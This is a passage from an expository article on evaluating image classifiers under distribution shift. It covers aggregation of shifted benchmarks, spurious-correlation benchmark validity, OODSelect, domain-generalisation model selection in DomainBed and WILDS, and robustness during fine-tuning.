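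The second reading is the better guide for choosing a model, as long as the user knows which kinds of image the model will be used on. It is much less helpful for conditions that nobody anticipated. The results on MNIST and the doodles show that a model with broad training can still fail badly on pictures that people find easy. The first reading is the right one for claims about a training method or an architecture, because otherwise gains from a better collection of images can be mistaken for gains from the method or architecture.

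Many of ImageNet-C's corruptions, such as blur and JPEG compression, are common in web images, so a web-trained model's low error on them may only reflect familiarity. *LAION-C* (2025) introduces a test set of corruptions designed to be rare in web data. It also reports a psychophysics laboratory study with human participants, which matters because a strange corruption might make the object unrecognisable to anyone.

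One drawback of such a test is that distortions that are rare on the web may also be rare wherever people use the model. LAION-C is public, so future training sets may include its images, or developers may train on similar distortions. It was also designed around LAION, so its distortions may not be new to models trained on private data.

Retraining the model without images in the test set's style gives a more direct answer, but it is expensive and needs access to the training images. When developers publish a score on a shifted test set, they can at least search their training data for images in that style and report the share they find.

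## Which shifts are chosen and how they are averaged

Papers that report several shifted test sets often average the scores. The ranking of two models can then depend on which sets the average includes and how it weights them. The scores below are invented.

| | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 78% | 88% | 66% | 60% | 73.0% |
| Model H | 76% | 86% | 64% | 72% | 74.5% |

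Model G is 2 points ahead on three of the four sets, but H has the higher mean because it leads by 12 points on ImageNet-A. Without ImageNet-A, G would win by 77.3% to 75.3%. If ImageNet-A has weight w in the average, H comes out ahead only when

12w > 2(1 − w)

which means a weight above 1/7, or about 14%. A plain mean of four sets gives it 25%.

In the DINOv3 paper's scores, given earlier, SigLIP 2 beats DINOv3 by 0.2 to 1.1 points on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but loses by 2.3 points on ImageNet-A. DINOv3 therefore has the higher mean, by about 0.1 points. That gap is too small to justify choosing one model over the other, but a table ranked by mean would still put DINOv3 first.

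ImageNet-A often has this much influence because, among models stronger than ResNet-50, scores vary far more on it than on ImageNetV2. For these models, the four-set mean can largely reflect performance on images selected partly because one network misclassified them. The mean also counts artwork twice, since ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch both consist mostly of renditions.

### Other ways to combine the scores

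*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) discusses several alternatives to the plain mean. One is the geometric mean, which for four sets is the fourth root of the product of the scores. Another is the average rank, which uses only each model's position on each set. The table applies these and two other rules to G and H.

| Rule | Model G | Model H | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
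| Plain mean | 73.0% | 74.5% | H |
| One accuracy over all images pooled | 73.5% | 72.6% | G |
| Geometric mean | 72.2% | 74.1% | H |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 1.25 | 1.75 | G |
| Lowest score on any set | 60% | 64% | H |

Pooling favours G because ImageNet-A has only 7,500 of the 97,500 images, or about 8%. It also gives ImageNet-Sketch more than half of the weight, only because that dataset has more images.

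Ranks stop one set with widely spread scores from dominating, but they treat a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 12. Dehghani and colleagues mention a variant that counts models within the same one-point band as tied. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes another rank-based method, the Kemeny consensus, which picks the order that disagrees least, on average, with the separate rankings. With only two models, this amounts to a majority vote, so G wins.

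### How often the winner changes

Dehghani and colleagues measured how the choice of tests affects model rankings on real benchmarks. SuperGLUE has eight language tasks, so there are 70 ways to pick four of them. When they ranked about 55 models by their mean score on each set of four, six different models came first at least once, and the top three appeared in almost 60 different orders.

The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB) has 19 tasks in three groups: ordinary photographs, specialised images such as satellite pictures, and questions about the structure of a scene, such as how far away an object is. Ranking 32 image models on the structural tasks alone gave a Kendall's τ of about 0.7 with the full ranking, so about 85% of pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings. For single tasks, the average τ was about 0.60, and some tasks had a negative τ. The best model also depended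 on the group.

On a third benchmark, which tests models on very long inputs, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks that Dehghani and colleagues list. It won by doing fairly well on all of them, which matters more to a user who has all of those tasks than to a user who has only one.

These results probably overstate the problem for shifted versions of ImageNet, because VTAB's tasks require quite different skills, whereas ImageNetV2 and the original test set rank ordinary classifiers almost identically. Counting different winners also ignores how close the top scores were, and some of the changes may be noise. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a similar finding about league tables of surgeons, where the differences shrank once analysts accounted for uncertainty.

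*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* compares benchmark suites, including VTAB, and reports that the more the order of models differs between a suite's tasks, the more an irrelevant change to the tasks can alter the overall ranking. A suite whose tests all rank models in the same order is stable, but most of its tests are redundant.

*Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) treats the choice of datasets as an explicit search for a small subset that ranks models in the same order as the full collection. This saves computing time, but the subset reproduces any imbalance in the collection. If half of the full collection is artwork, a subset that preserves its ranking will also favour models that are good at artwork.

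### Benchmarks for one purpose that disagree

Benchmarks built to measure the same thing agree less than one might expect. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined agreement among benchmarks that compare methods of reducing a model's reliance on spurious correlations. These benchmarks divide the test data into groups, such as waterbirds photographed on land, and score a method by its accuracy on the group where it does worst.

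Bell and colleagues started with published results for 22 methods. Scores on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with scores on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is the label and gender is the spurious feature. They correlated negatively with scores on NICO++, which shows objects in different settings. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was second-worst on NICO++.

The scores had a standard deviation of about 6 points on both benchmarks, so the disagreement does not come from one being too easy to separate the methods. Variation between runs may explain some of it, since a different method, LISA, was best on Waterbirds in Bell and colleagues' own experiments. But random variation alone should push the correlation towards zero, and it was negative.

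### What a valid benchmark should do

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements:

- **ERM failure:** a model with ordinary training should be clearly less accurate on some groups than on others. Otherwise there is nothing for a special method to fix.
- **Discriminative power:** different methods should get different scores.
- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones.

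To apply the third requirement, they needed a measure of similarity. They trained the same network twice, once with ERM and once with a reweighted loss that gives each training example a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. The second model has less to gain from a shortcut that works only for the large groups. They then compared how much probability each model assigned to the correct labels of the worst group:

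K = log [ P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ERM model) ]

For a single image, if the reweighted model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 and the ERM model gives it 0.5, K is ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. A high K means that the spurious correlation causes much of the task's difficulty. If K is near zero, penalising the shortcut hardly helps.

K depends on how often the shortcut occurs with the label and on how easily the network learns the shortcut and the real task. It behaved as intended when Bell and colleagues altered the data. K rose when they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA, and fell when they covered the Waterbirds backgrounds with noise. A copy of Waterbirds that they made with urban and rural backgrounds had the same K as the original, 1.32.

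For each benchmark, they then plotted its agreement with every other benchmark against the difference in K. Agreement should fall as the difference grows. The last column below gives how steeply agreement falls, so higher is better. The two columns before it give standard deviations in percentage points.

| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups under ERM | Spread between methods | Convergent validity |
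|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments (text) | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Coloured MNIST (digits) | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
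| MultiNLI (text) | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds, fails all three requirements. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only the third. Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants as a control with no usable shortcut, so its failure suggests that the requirements work as intended.

The case against ImageNetBG is strong because an ordinarily trained network is almost equally accurate on all of its groups. Judgements about the middle of the table are less certain, because MetaShift passes with a spread of 3.0 points between methods while ImageNetBG fails with 2.2, and each convergent validity figure comes from a line fitted to only a few benchmarks.

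### Choosing a method from several benchmarks

Bell and colleagues also checked whether their analysis helps someone choose a method for a new dataset. They treated each dataset in turn as the new one and compared three ways of choosing. Averaging over all benchmarks selected GroupDRO. Averaging over only the valid benchmarks selected ReSample, which was more accurate on the worst group in six of nine cases. The third way, taking the best method from the valid benchmark with the closest K, did at least as well as both averages in five of eight cases.

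The gains support averaging over valid benchmarks rather than using the closest one. On the eight datasets where all three approaches apply, averaging over valid benchmarks improved on the usual average by 0.8 points, while using the closest benchmark improved on it by 0.3. Most of the difference comes from MetaShift, where using the closest benchmark led to choosing a method nearly 8 points worse than ReSample. Eight datasets are too few to firmly establish either gain.

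K may be more useful for showing when a whole class of methods is irrelevant. Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from many countries, has a low K. Models do worse on photographs from some regions, but spurious correlations may not be the main reason, so methods designed to remove them may not help much.

### Shifts that leave a shortcut useful

Many shifted test sets come from research on domain generalisation, which aims to build models that work on data from new sources. Its two main collections are DomainBed and WILDS. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed has seven image datasets and WILDS has ten real-world ones, including satellite images and tissue slides. The NICO++ paper found that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts.

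On many of these test sets, plain ERM is at least as accurate as any special method. This is odd if ERM models rely on spurious correlations that fail under shift. Either the correlations do little harm in practice, or the test sets don't include the shifts that would make them harmful. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*

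In their account, a shift tests reliance on a spurious feature only if using that feature makes the model worse on the shifted data. It isn't enough for the feature to become less reliable. Suppose, in an invented case, that a model looking only at the animal gets 75% of pictures right anywhere, while the background alone gives the right answer for 90% of the training pictures. A model that goes by the background for a share r of pictures, and by the animal for the rest, has an ID accuracy of 75 + 15r. If the background is right for q% of the shifted pictures, its shifted accuracy is

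75 + (q − 75) × r

| Test pictures | Animal only (r = 0) | Half and half (r = 0.5) | Background only (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, background right for 90% | 75% | 82.5% | 90% |
| Shifted, background right for 80% | 75% | 77.5% | 80% |
| Shifted, background right for 50% | 75% | 62.5% | 50% |
| Shifted, background right for 10% | 75% | 42.5% | 10% |

Under the first shift, the background is less reliable than before but still more reliable than the animal. A model that relies more on the background does better on both tests, so a researcher would conclude that ignoring backgrounds is a mistake. Relying on the background lowers accuracy only when q falls below 75.

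Coloured MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, meets the condition by design. In two of its versions, colour correlates strongly with the label in the same direction, and in a third the correlation is reversed. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that ordinary methods were accurate on the first two and poor on the third. Testing only on the first two would have made relying on colour seem harmless.

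The Stanford HAI article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a collection of X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment. A model learned to detect the tube. Testing it on X-rays taken before treatment would expose the problem, but testing it on X-rays from a second hospital would not if that hospital also X-rays patients after treatment.

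### What a strong positive line suggests

If a shift penalises a shortcut, a model that gains in-distribution (ID) accuracy by using that shortcut loses accuracy on the shifted data. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that the strong positive relation between ID and shifted accuracy, known as accuracy on the line, should then disappear. A test set that shows this relation probably lacks such a shift, and they call such a test set misspecified for measuring robustness to spurious correlations.

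*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* found that most leading datasets, including many in DomainBed and WILDS, still show a strong correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. A later version of the paper judges only a few datasets well specified and recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can break associations that normally hold. Stanford HAI reports that the researchers also found spurious correlations to be a concern in CivilComments, a collection of reader comments from news sites.

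The line is good grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't settle the matter. Change the invented case so that every model goes by the background for half of the pictures, while the models differ in how well they recognise animals. If the background is right for only 10% of the shifted pictures, then

ID accuracy = 45 + half of the animal accuracy

shifted accuracy = 5 + half of the animal accuracy

The models fall on a perfect line, even though each scores 40 points lower under the shift. The line appears because the models differ in skill but rely on the shortcut equally. To rule out this explanation, a researcher would need to include models known to differ in how much they rely on it.

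Test images that are too alike can scatter the results, as Miller and colleagues suspected for the tissue slides in Camelyon17. The lack of a linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original and shifted test sets therefore doesn't prove that the shifted set is well specified.

A misspecified test set can still be useful for other purposes. Models' accuracy on ImageNetV2 closely follows a linear trend with their accuracy on the original ImageNet test set. ImageNetV2 is a poor test of methods that remove spurious correlations, but it does show whether a model copes with a new collection of photographs.

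### How a total can hide a falling group

Averaging can also mislead within a single test set. Suppose 700 of 1,000 shifted images are easier for models with higher ID accuracy, while the other 300 are harder for them.

| Images | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| First group (700) | 60%, or 420 right | 80%, or 560 right |
| Second group (300) | 60%, or 180 right | 40%, or 120 right |
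| All (1,000) | 60%, or 600 right | 68%, or 680 right |

The total rises by 8 points, and a plot of many such models would show an upward-sloping line without showing that the stronger model makes 60 more mistakes on the second group.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups with a method called OODSelect. It needs no information about what the images show. It works as follows:

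1. Train a large number of varied models on the same ID data. Salaudeen and colleagues used between 710 and 4,200 per dataset.
2. Measure each model's ID accuracy, and record which shifted images it gets right.
3. Decide how many images, S, to select. Give every shifted image a weight between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights step by step to make the following quantity as small as possible:

   correlation(ID accuracy, accuracy on the weighted images) + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

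The first term favors images on which better models do worse. The second, weighted by λ, keeps the number of selected images close to S. The correlation is then recalculated with models that were not used in the search, and the procedure is repeated for other values of S.

They call the correlation clearly negative if it is −0.3 or lower. For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset they list, with its Pearson and Spearman correlations. Pearson's uses probit-transformed accuracies, and Spearman's uses only the order of the models.

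| Shifted test set | Pearson, all images | Size of subset | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, photographs from a new dataset | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
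| Terra Incognita, a new camera location | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Random subsets of the same sizes kept a strong positive correlation, so a smaller test set does not by itself reverse the relation. The reversal is clearest for the X-rays and CivilComments. For PACS and hospital 5, Spearman's correlation is positive, so the order of the models did not reverse. A few models with extreme accuracies may have produced the negative Pearson correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues say that their conclusions hold under both measures, which is too strong for these two subsets. A smaller hospital 5 subset, with 15,000 images, does reverse on both measures.

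A selected subset can cover 77% of a test set even if better models do worse on only a minority of the images. In the example with 1,000 images, suppose the subset contains the 300 images of the second group and 299 from the first. The stronger model would get 60 fewer right on the 300 and about 59.8 more right on the 299, so its accuracy on the combined 599 images would be slightly lower than the weaker model's. OODSelect could therefore select a subset of about 60% of the images when better models do worse on only 30%. The percentages in the table are best read as upper limits on the size of the affected group.

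### Whether the search created the result

The obvious objection to OODSelect is that anyone who searches thousands of images for a pattern will find it in some of them by chance. To address this, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose its settings and the last 20% to calculate the correlations. The pattern persisted in the last group, where it should have vanished if it depended on chance mistakes by particular models.

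The test would be too easy if the last group contained near-copies of the models used in the search, such as a slightly larger network of the same design. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with different families of architecture in the two groups. In the example they show, the chest X-rays, the negative correlation weakened but remained. This is good evidence that many models trained on these X-rays share the weakness. But the X-rays had already given the strongest results, so the same check might have turned out worse on other data.

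All of these checks used new models on the same images. Applying the finding to new images would require a description of what the selected images have in common.

Wrong labels could produce the same pattern. Better models are more likely to be marked wrong on mislabelled images, so OODSelect would tend to select those images. Salaudeen and colleagues address label noise by examining the images that models miss most often, for which the correlation was usually close to zero. But accuracy on an image that every model misses cannot vary with model quality, whatever the reason for the mistakes. This comparison is therefore weak evidence about images on which only the better models are marked wrong.

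A more helpful result comes from their tests of zero-shot image-text models on the selected images. Models with higher ID accuracy also had higher accuracy on the subset, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. Wrong labels should lower the accuracy of any model that recognises the images well, including the zero-shot models. Label errors are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though checking a sample of the images by hand would be better evidence.

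The same result limits how useful the subsets are. Their images mislead models trained on one particular ID set, but a developer who starts from an image-text model may find nothing unusual about them. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against concluding that image-text models are robust, since these models may have trained on the test images.

### What the selected images have in common

In Terra Incognita, the wildlife-camera set, some of the selected pictures show partly hidden bobcats or come from infrared cameras, while daylight pictures of bobcats in the middle of the frame were left out. This is a plausible explanation, but it rests on examples.

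According to patient records, the selected X-rays differed significantly from the full set in sex, race, the presence of medical devices and conditions affecting the lining of the lungs. Patients with these lung-lining conditions made up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, an article from the researchers' university, reports that models with better overall results did worse on patients with these conditions or with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity. Showing this would require measuring the models' accuracy on all patients who have a condition, not just finding that the condition is 7 points more common in the subset.

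For the other image sets, Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe how the selected images differed from the ID images. The models gave unconvincing answers, including "x-ray or radiographic" for VLCS, a set of everyday photographs, and extreme weather for the sketches in PACS. The researchers call the descriptions inconsistent. They also found that subsets of different sizes overlap more than they would by chance. This shows that the search keeps selecting the same images, but it could do so even if those images shared nothing a person would recognise.

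Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in an early version of the paper that the positive correlation "is often an artifact" of combining different kinds of example, but changed this to "can be an artifact" in the conference version. The evidence supports the more cautious wording. OODSelect is a good way to find images worth examining, but a domain expert still has to work out whether they form a real group.

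### When the average is the right target

Salaudeen and colleagues also mention an opposing view, which they attribute to Wenzel and colleagues, that a correlation is not spurious if it holds across the shifted data as a whole. On this view, a model should use a feature if it helps on the mixture of images the model will be used on.

This is largely right for a user whose images resemble the test set. In the example with 1,000 images, the stronger model makes 320 mistakes and the weaker one 400. A user who searched for a subset on which the stronger model does worse, and rejected it for that reason, would get 80 more mistakes. The stronger model is the better choice until half of the user's images belong to the second group.

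Comparing models by average accuracy assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. The stronger model makes 140 fewer mistakes than the weaker one on the first group and 60 more on the second. If a mistake on the second group is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as one on the first, the weaker model is better. The second group might be patients whose disease is easily missed, who gain nothing from greater accuracy on everyone else. Salaudeen and colleagues add that an association between, say, occupation and gender can be common in both the training and test data. Average accuracy then looks fine even though people who don't fit the association get worse results.

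Averages are also useful only if their weights match the intended use. A hospital that knows its mix of patients can weight its results by that mix. The plain mean of ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A weights all four equally, which matches hardly anyone's mix of pictures. Papers should report the separate scores so that readers can apply their own weights. Someone sorting drawings would choose model G, while someone whose photographs are mostly as difficult as those in ImageNet-A would choose H.

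## Choosing models and settings with the shifted data

Before reporting a score, a researcher has to choose a learning rate (how far each training step moves the network's weights), the number of training steps, the strength of any extra penalty, and which saved copy of the network to test. A shifted test set measures performance on unfamiliar images only if nobody uses its scores to make these choices. A researcher who tries several settings and keeps the one with the best shifted score is using the test images for validation (comparing candidate models). The network never trains on those images, but they still influence which network the researcher chooses.

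### How picking the best score inflates it

Suppose a researcher tries 20 configurations that all have a true accuracy of 50%. Each measured score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 20 scores is then expected to be

50 + 2 × 1.87 ≈ 53.7%

where 1.87 is the expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. On fresh images the winner would score 50% on average, like the other 19. If the researcher compares it with a rival method that had only one try, the winner appears to lead by 3.7 points although the two are equally good.

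| Configurations tried | Expected best score, noise of 2 points | Expected best score, noise of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 52.3% | 50.6% |
| 20 | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 100 | 55.0% | 51.3% |

At 50% accuracy, sampling noise has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points on a test set of 625 images and 0.5 points on one of 10,000. The highest score is usually inflated by less than it would be if the noise were independent, because models tested on the same images tend to score too high or too low together. If the noise in any two scores has a correlation of 0.75, the expected best score among 20 models with 50% true accuracy falls to about 51.9% on the smaller set. Random variation between training runs adds to the inflation, and a larger test set doesn't reduce it.

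When the configurations really differ, the highest-scoring one may be better on this shift and would stay ahead on fresh images from the same source. But a learning rate that suits sketches may not suit photographs from a new hospital, so testing whether the choice carries over requires data from a different shift. Fresh images from the same source only correct for luck in the selection.

### Three rules for choosing a model

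The problem is acute in domain generalization, where researchers train on several sources of data, called domains, and test on one they left out. With PACS, for example, they might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and test on sketches. Most methods designed for this task add a penalty to the ordinary training loss, and researchers have to set its strength without any labelled sketches.

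Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that some papers chose settings by little-studied rules of thumb and others didn't describe how they chose them. Readers therefore couldn't rule out that the researchers had used the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and they compare three such rules:

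- **Training-domain validation:** hold back some images from every training domain and choose the model that is most accurate on them. This makes sense if the test domain resembles the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation:** train several models with the same settings, each without one of the training domains, and test each model on the domain it missed. Choose the settings with the best average, then retrain on all the training domains. This makes sense if the training and test domains are like random draws from one larger collection of domains.
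- **Test-domain validation, or the oracle:** choose the model that is most accurate on held-back images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept this as a valid benchmark result, but it indicates how much a better rule could gain. They allowed one look per configuration, at the end of training.

In the 2021 conference version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared 14 algorithms, including plain ERM, on seven datasets. Two consist of coloured or rotated handwritten digits, one is the wildlife-camera set Terra Incognita, and the other four (PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet) combine pictures from different sources or in different styles. They tried 20 random configurations for every algorithm and test domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in total. They released the software as DomainBed.

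The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets for five of the algorithms. CORAL pushes the network's features toward the same means and covariances in every domain. Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, IRM aims to learn features on which the same classifier is best in every domain, and Group DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors.

| Algorithm | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
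|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Mixup | 66.7% | 63.8% | 69.0% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under any of the three rules, but in their table CORAL leads ERM by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation. They found no statistically significant improvement over ERM. Still, CORAL has the highest average under all three rules, so it may have a small real advantage. They recommend either ERM or CORAL to practitioners.

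Carefully tuned ERM also did about as well as the best published methods. It averaged 81.9% on four of the datasets, compared with 81.6% for the best published competitor on each, although on PACS it scored 85.5% against 87.8%. Much of this performance came from using a larger network. Replacing an 18-layer ResNet with a 50-layer one raised ERM's average by 3.7 points, more than any special method gained over ERM in the main comparison. Researchers who test a new method on a larger network than its competitors used could easily mistake the network's gain for the method's.

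### When the selection rule decides the result

Choosing with the oracle instead of training-domain validation raised ERM's average by 2.1 points. Nearly all of this came from Terra Incognita, which rose from 46.1% to 53.0%, and Coloured MNIST, which rose from 51.5% to 57.8%. PACS gained 1.2 points, and no other dataset changed by more than 0.4. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used separate images for choosing the model and for scoring it, so the gain didn't come from the kind of luck that produces 53.7% when choosing among 20 equal configurations. The chosen settings suited the test domain better, but a developer without labelled images from that domain couldn't have found them.

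On Coloured MNIST, the size of IRM's advantage over ERM depends on the selection rule. IRM scores 52.0% against ERM's 51.5% with training-domain validation, and 67.7% against 57.8% with the oracle. When the test domain is the one with the reversed colours, a configuration of IRM that has learned to ignore colour scores lower on held-back training images than a model that uses it. The oracle result supports the claim that IRM can produce a better classifier, but a developer would need labelled test images to know which of the 20 classifiers that was.

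Leave-one-domain-out validation gave ERM an average accuracy 3.4 points lower than training-domain validation did, although it sounds closer to the real task. About 2 of those points come from Coloured MNIST, which has only three domains, so leaving one out changes the problem completely. On VLCS and DomainNet, ERM's accuracy differs by 0.3 points between the two methods.

The search for settings also adds uncertainty. MMD, another method that matches features across domains, averaged 66.8% with training-domain validation in the 2020 version of the study and 63.3% in the 2021 version. Most of the drop comes from DomainNet, where MMD fell from 39.4% to 23.4%, with a standard error of 9.5 points across the three repetitions. At least one repetition probably went badly wrong. MMD's average drop of 3.5 points is about twice the largest gap between ERM and any algorithm other than MMD in the later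 version.

Later work has mostly tried to explain the result. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) notes that most special methods beat ERM on toy problems such as Coloured MNIST but not significantly on realistic ones, and it classifies the ways they fail. In some cases a method fits even the training data poorly, while in others the network's features don't separate the classes in the test domain. The difference matters for choosing a model because held-back training images can reveal the first kind of failure but not one that appears only in the new domain.

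In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) propose a way to choose models without test images. Their method learns one set of features meant to hold in every domain and another set specific to each domain. The two sets should be statistically independent among images with the same label, and the researchers measure how close they come to this. They report that choosing models by such measures worked better than standard validation. The argument depends on the new domain having the same causal structure as the training domains, which a developer can't check in advance.

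### A separate shifted validation set

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) offers a practical compromise that lets researchers choose settings on shifted images and still have a test domain they haven't used. Most of the benchmark's datasets have one set of domains for training, another for validation and a third for the final test. In the wildlife-camera dataset, each set of photographs comes from different cameras, with more than 200 used for training. In a satellite dataset, the training images date from before 2013, the validation images from 2013 to 2015 and the test images from 2016 or later.

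The results resemble DomainBed's. The table shows scores for four of the ten datasets, and higher is better. The wildlife score is macro F1, which accounts for both missed animals and false alarms and weights rare and common species equally. The other scores are accuracies.

| Task | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species at new cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumours at a new hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
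| Land use from satellites, worst region | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

The special methods do clearly better only on the comments, where the test groups also appear in training but some are rare. Even there, Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM to their code, which trained the model on the rare groups more often. On the tumour task, scores have standard deviations of 6 to 8 points across training runs, so the differences are hard to interpret.

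Koh and colleagues found that choosing by shifted validation images gave test performance at least as good as choosing by in-distribution ones. This seems to conflict with DomainBed, where validating on the training domains worked better than validating on held-out domains. They suggest that the number of domains may explain the difference. A model meant for a new camera can learn from hundreds of other cameras. With only a few image styles, a model's results on cartoons are little help in predicting how it will handle photographs. The two studies also compared the selection methods in slightly different ways.

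Validating on a separate shift keeps researchers from tuning on the test domain, but it helps only if the validation shift resembles the test shift. One set of new cameras probably does resemble another. The tumour dataset has only five hospitals, so a setting that works at the validation hospital may just suit the way that hospital stains slides. A satellite validation set from 2013 to 2015 can't test a model on a kind of building that first appears in 2016. If research teams check their test scores before deciding which method to publish, the field gradually starts using the test set as a validation set. Recht and colleagues found little sign of this on ImageNet after years of reuse, but that may not hold for shifted sets, many of which have far fewer domains than ImageNet has images.

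WILDS also checks whether shifted images are simply harder. Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included images from the test domains, then compared it with the ordinary model on the same kind of test images. On the satellite images, accuracy in the worst region was 48.6% for the second model and 32.3% for the ordinary one, so difficulty alone can't explain the ordinary model's low score. However, WILDS can't show how often real shifts do serious harm, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which the shift caused a large drop in performance and left out several others, including some based on Yelp reviews.

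### When to stop fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, a developer takes a network already trained on a large collection of images and trains it further on the task of interest. The developer can save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, at any point during this training. Choosing among checkpoints is another kind of model selection, and it can change how robust the model looks.

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) took networks pretrained on JFT, Google's collection of about 300 million images, and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. After every pass through the ImageNet training set, they measured effective robustness, the distance between a model's accuracy on shifted data and the trend for ordinary models. It rose at first and then declined. By the end of fine-tuning, it had disappeared on ImageNetV2, though some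 remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

Networks trained from random weights never showed much effective robustness, even though they also passed through low accuracies, so low accuracy alone doesn't explain the pretrained models' peak in effective robustness. Larger networks and larger, more varied pretraining datasets produced higher peaks, while changing the learning rate or loss function made little difference. At their peak, the pretrained models correctly classified 10% of the images that every other model in the comparison got wrong.

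A peak doesn't necessarily mean that developers should stop there. An invented example uses the earlier baseline, where the shift multiplies an ordinary model's odds of being right by 0.61.

| Checkpoint | ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Baseline | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70% | 64.0% | 58.6% | +5.4 points |
| Final | 80% | 70.8% | 70.8% | 0 |

Andreassen and colleagues found that accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images rose as training continued, while effective robustness faded. The final checkpoint had no effective robustness left but was still the more accurate on both kinds of image, so stopping early would have given them a worse model. Similarly, fine-tuning on only the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training images raised the peak in effective robustness but gave lower ordinary accuracy than fine-tuning on 5,000 random ones. They tried several ways of keeping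 effective robustness at high accuracy, and none worked.

### Averaging the weights before and after

Fine-tuning can also lower shifted accuracy outright, and for CLIP it often does. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models*, introduced a simple remedy called WiSE-FT. If θ₀ stands for all the weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ for the same weights after fine-tuning, the new model has the weights

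θ(α) = (1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ₁

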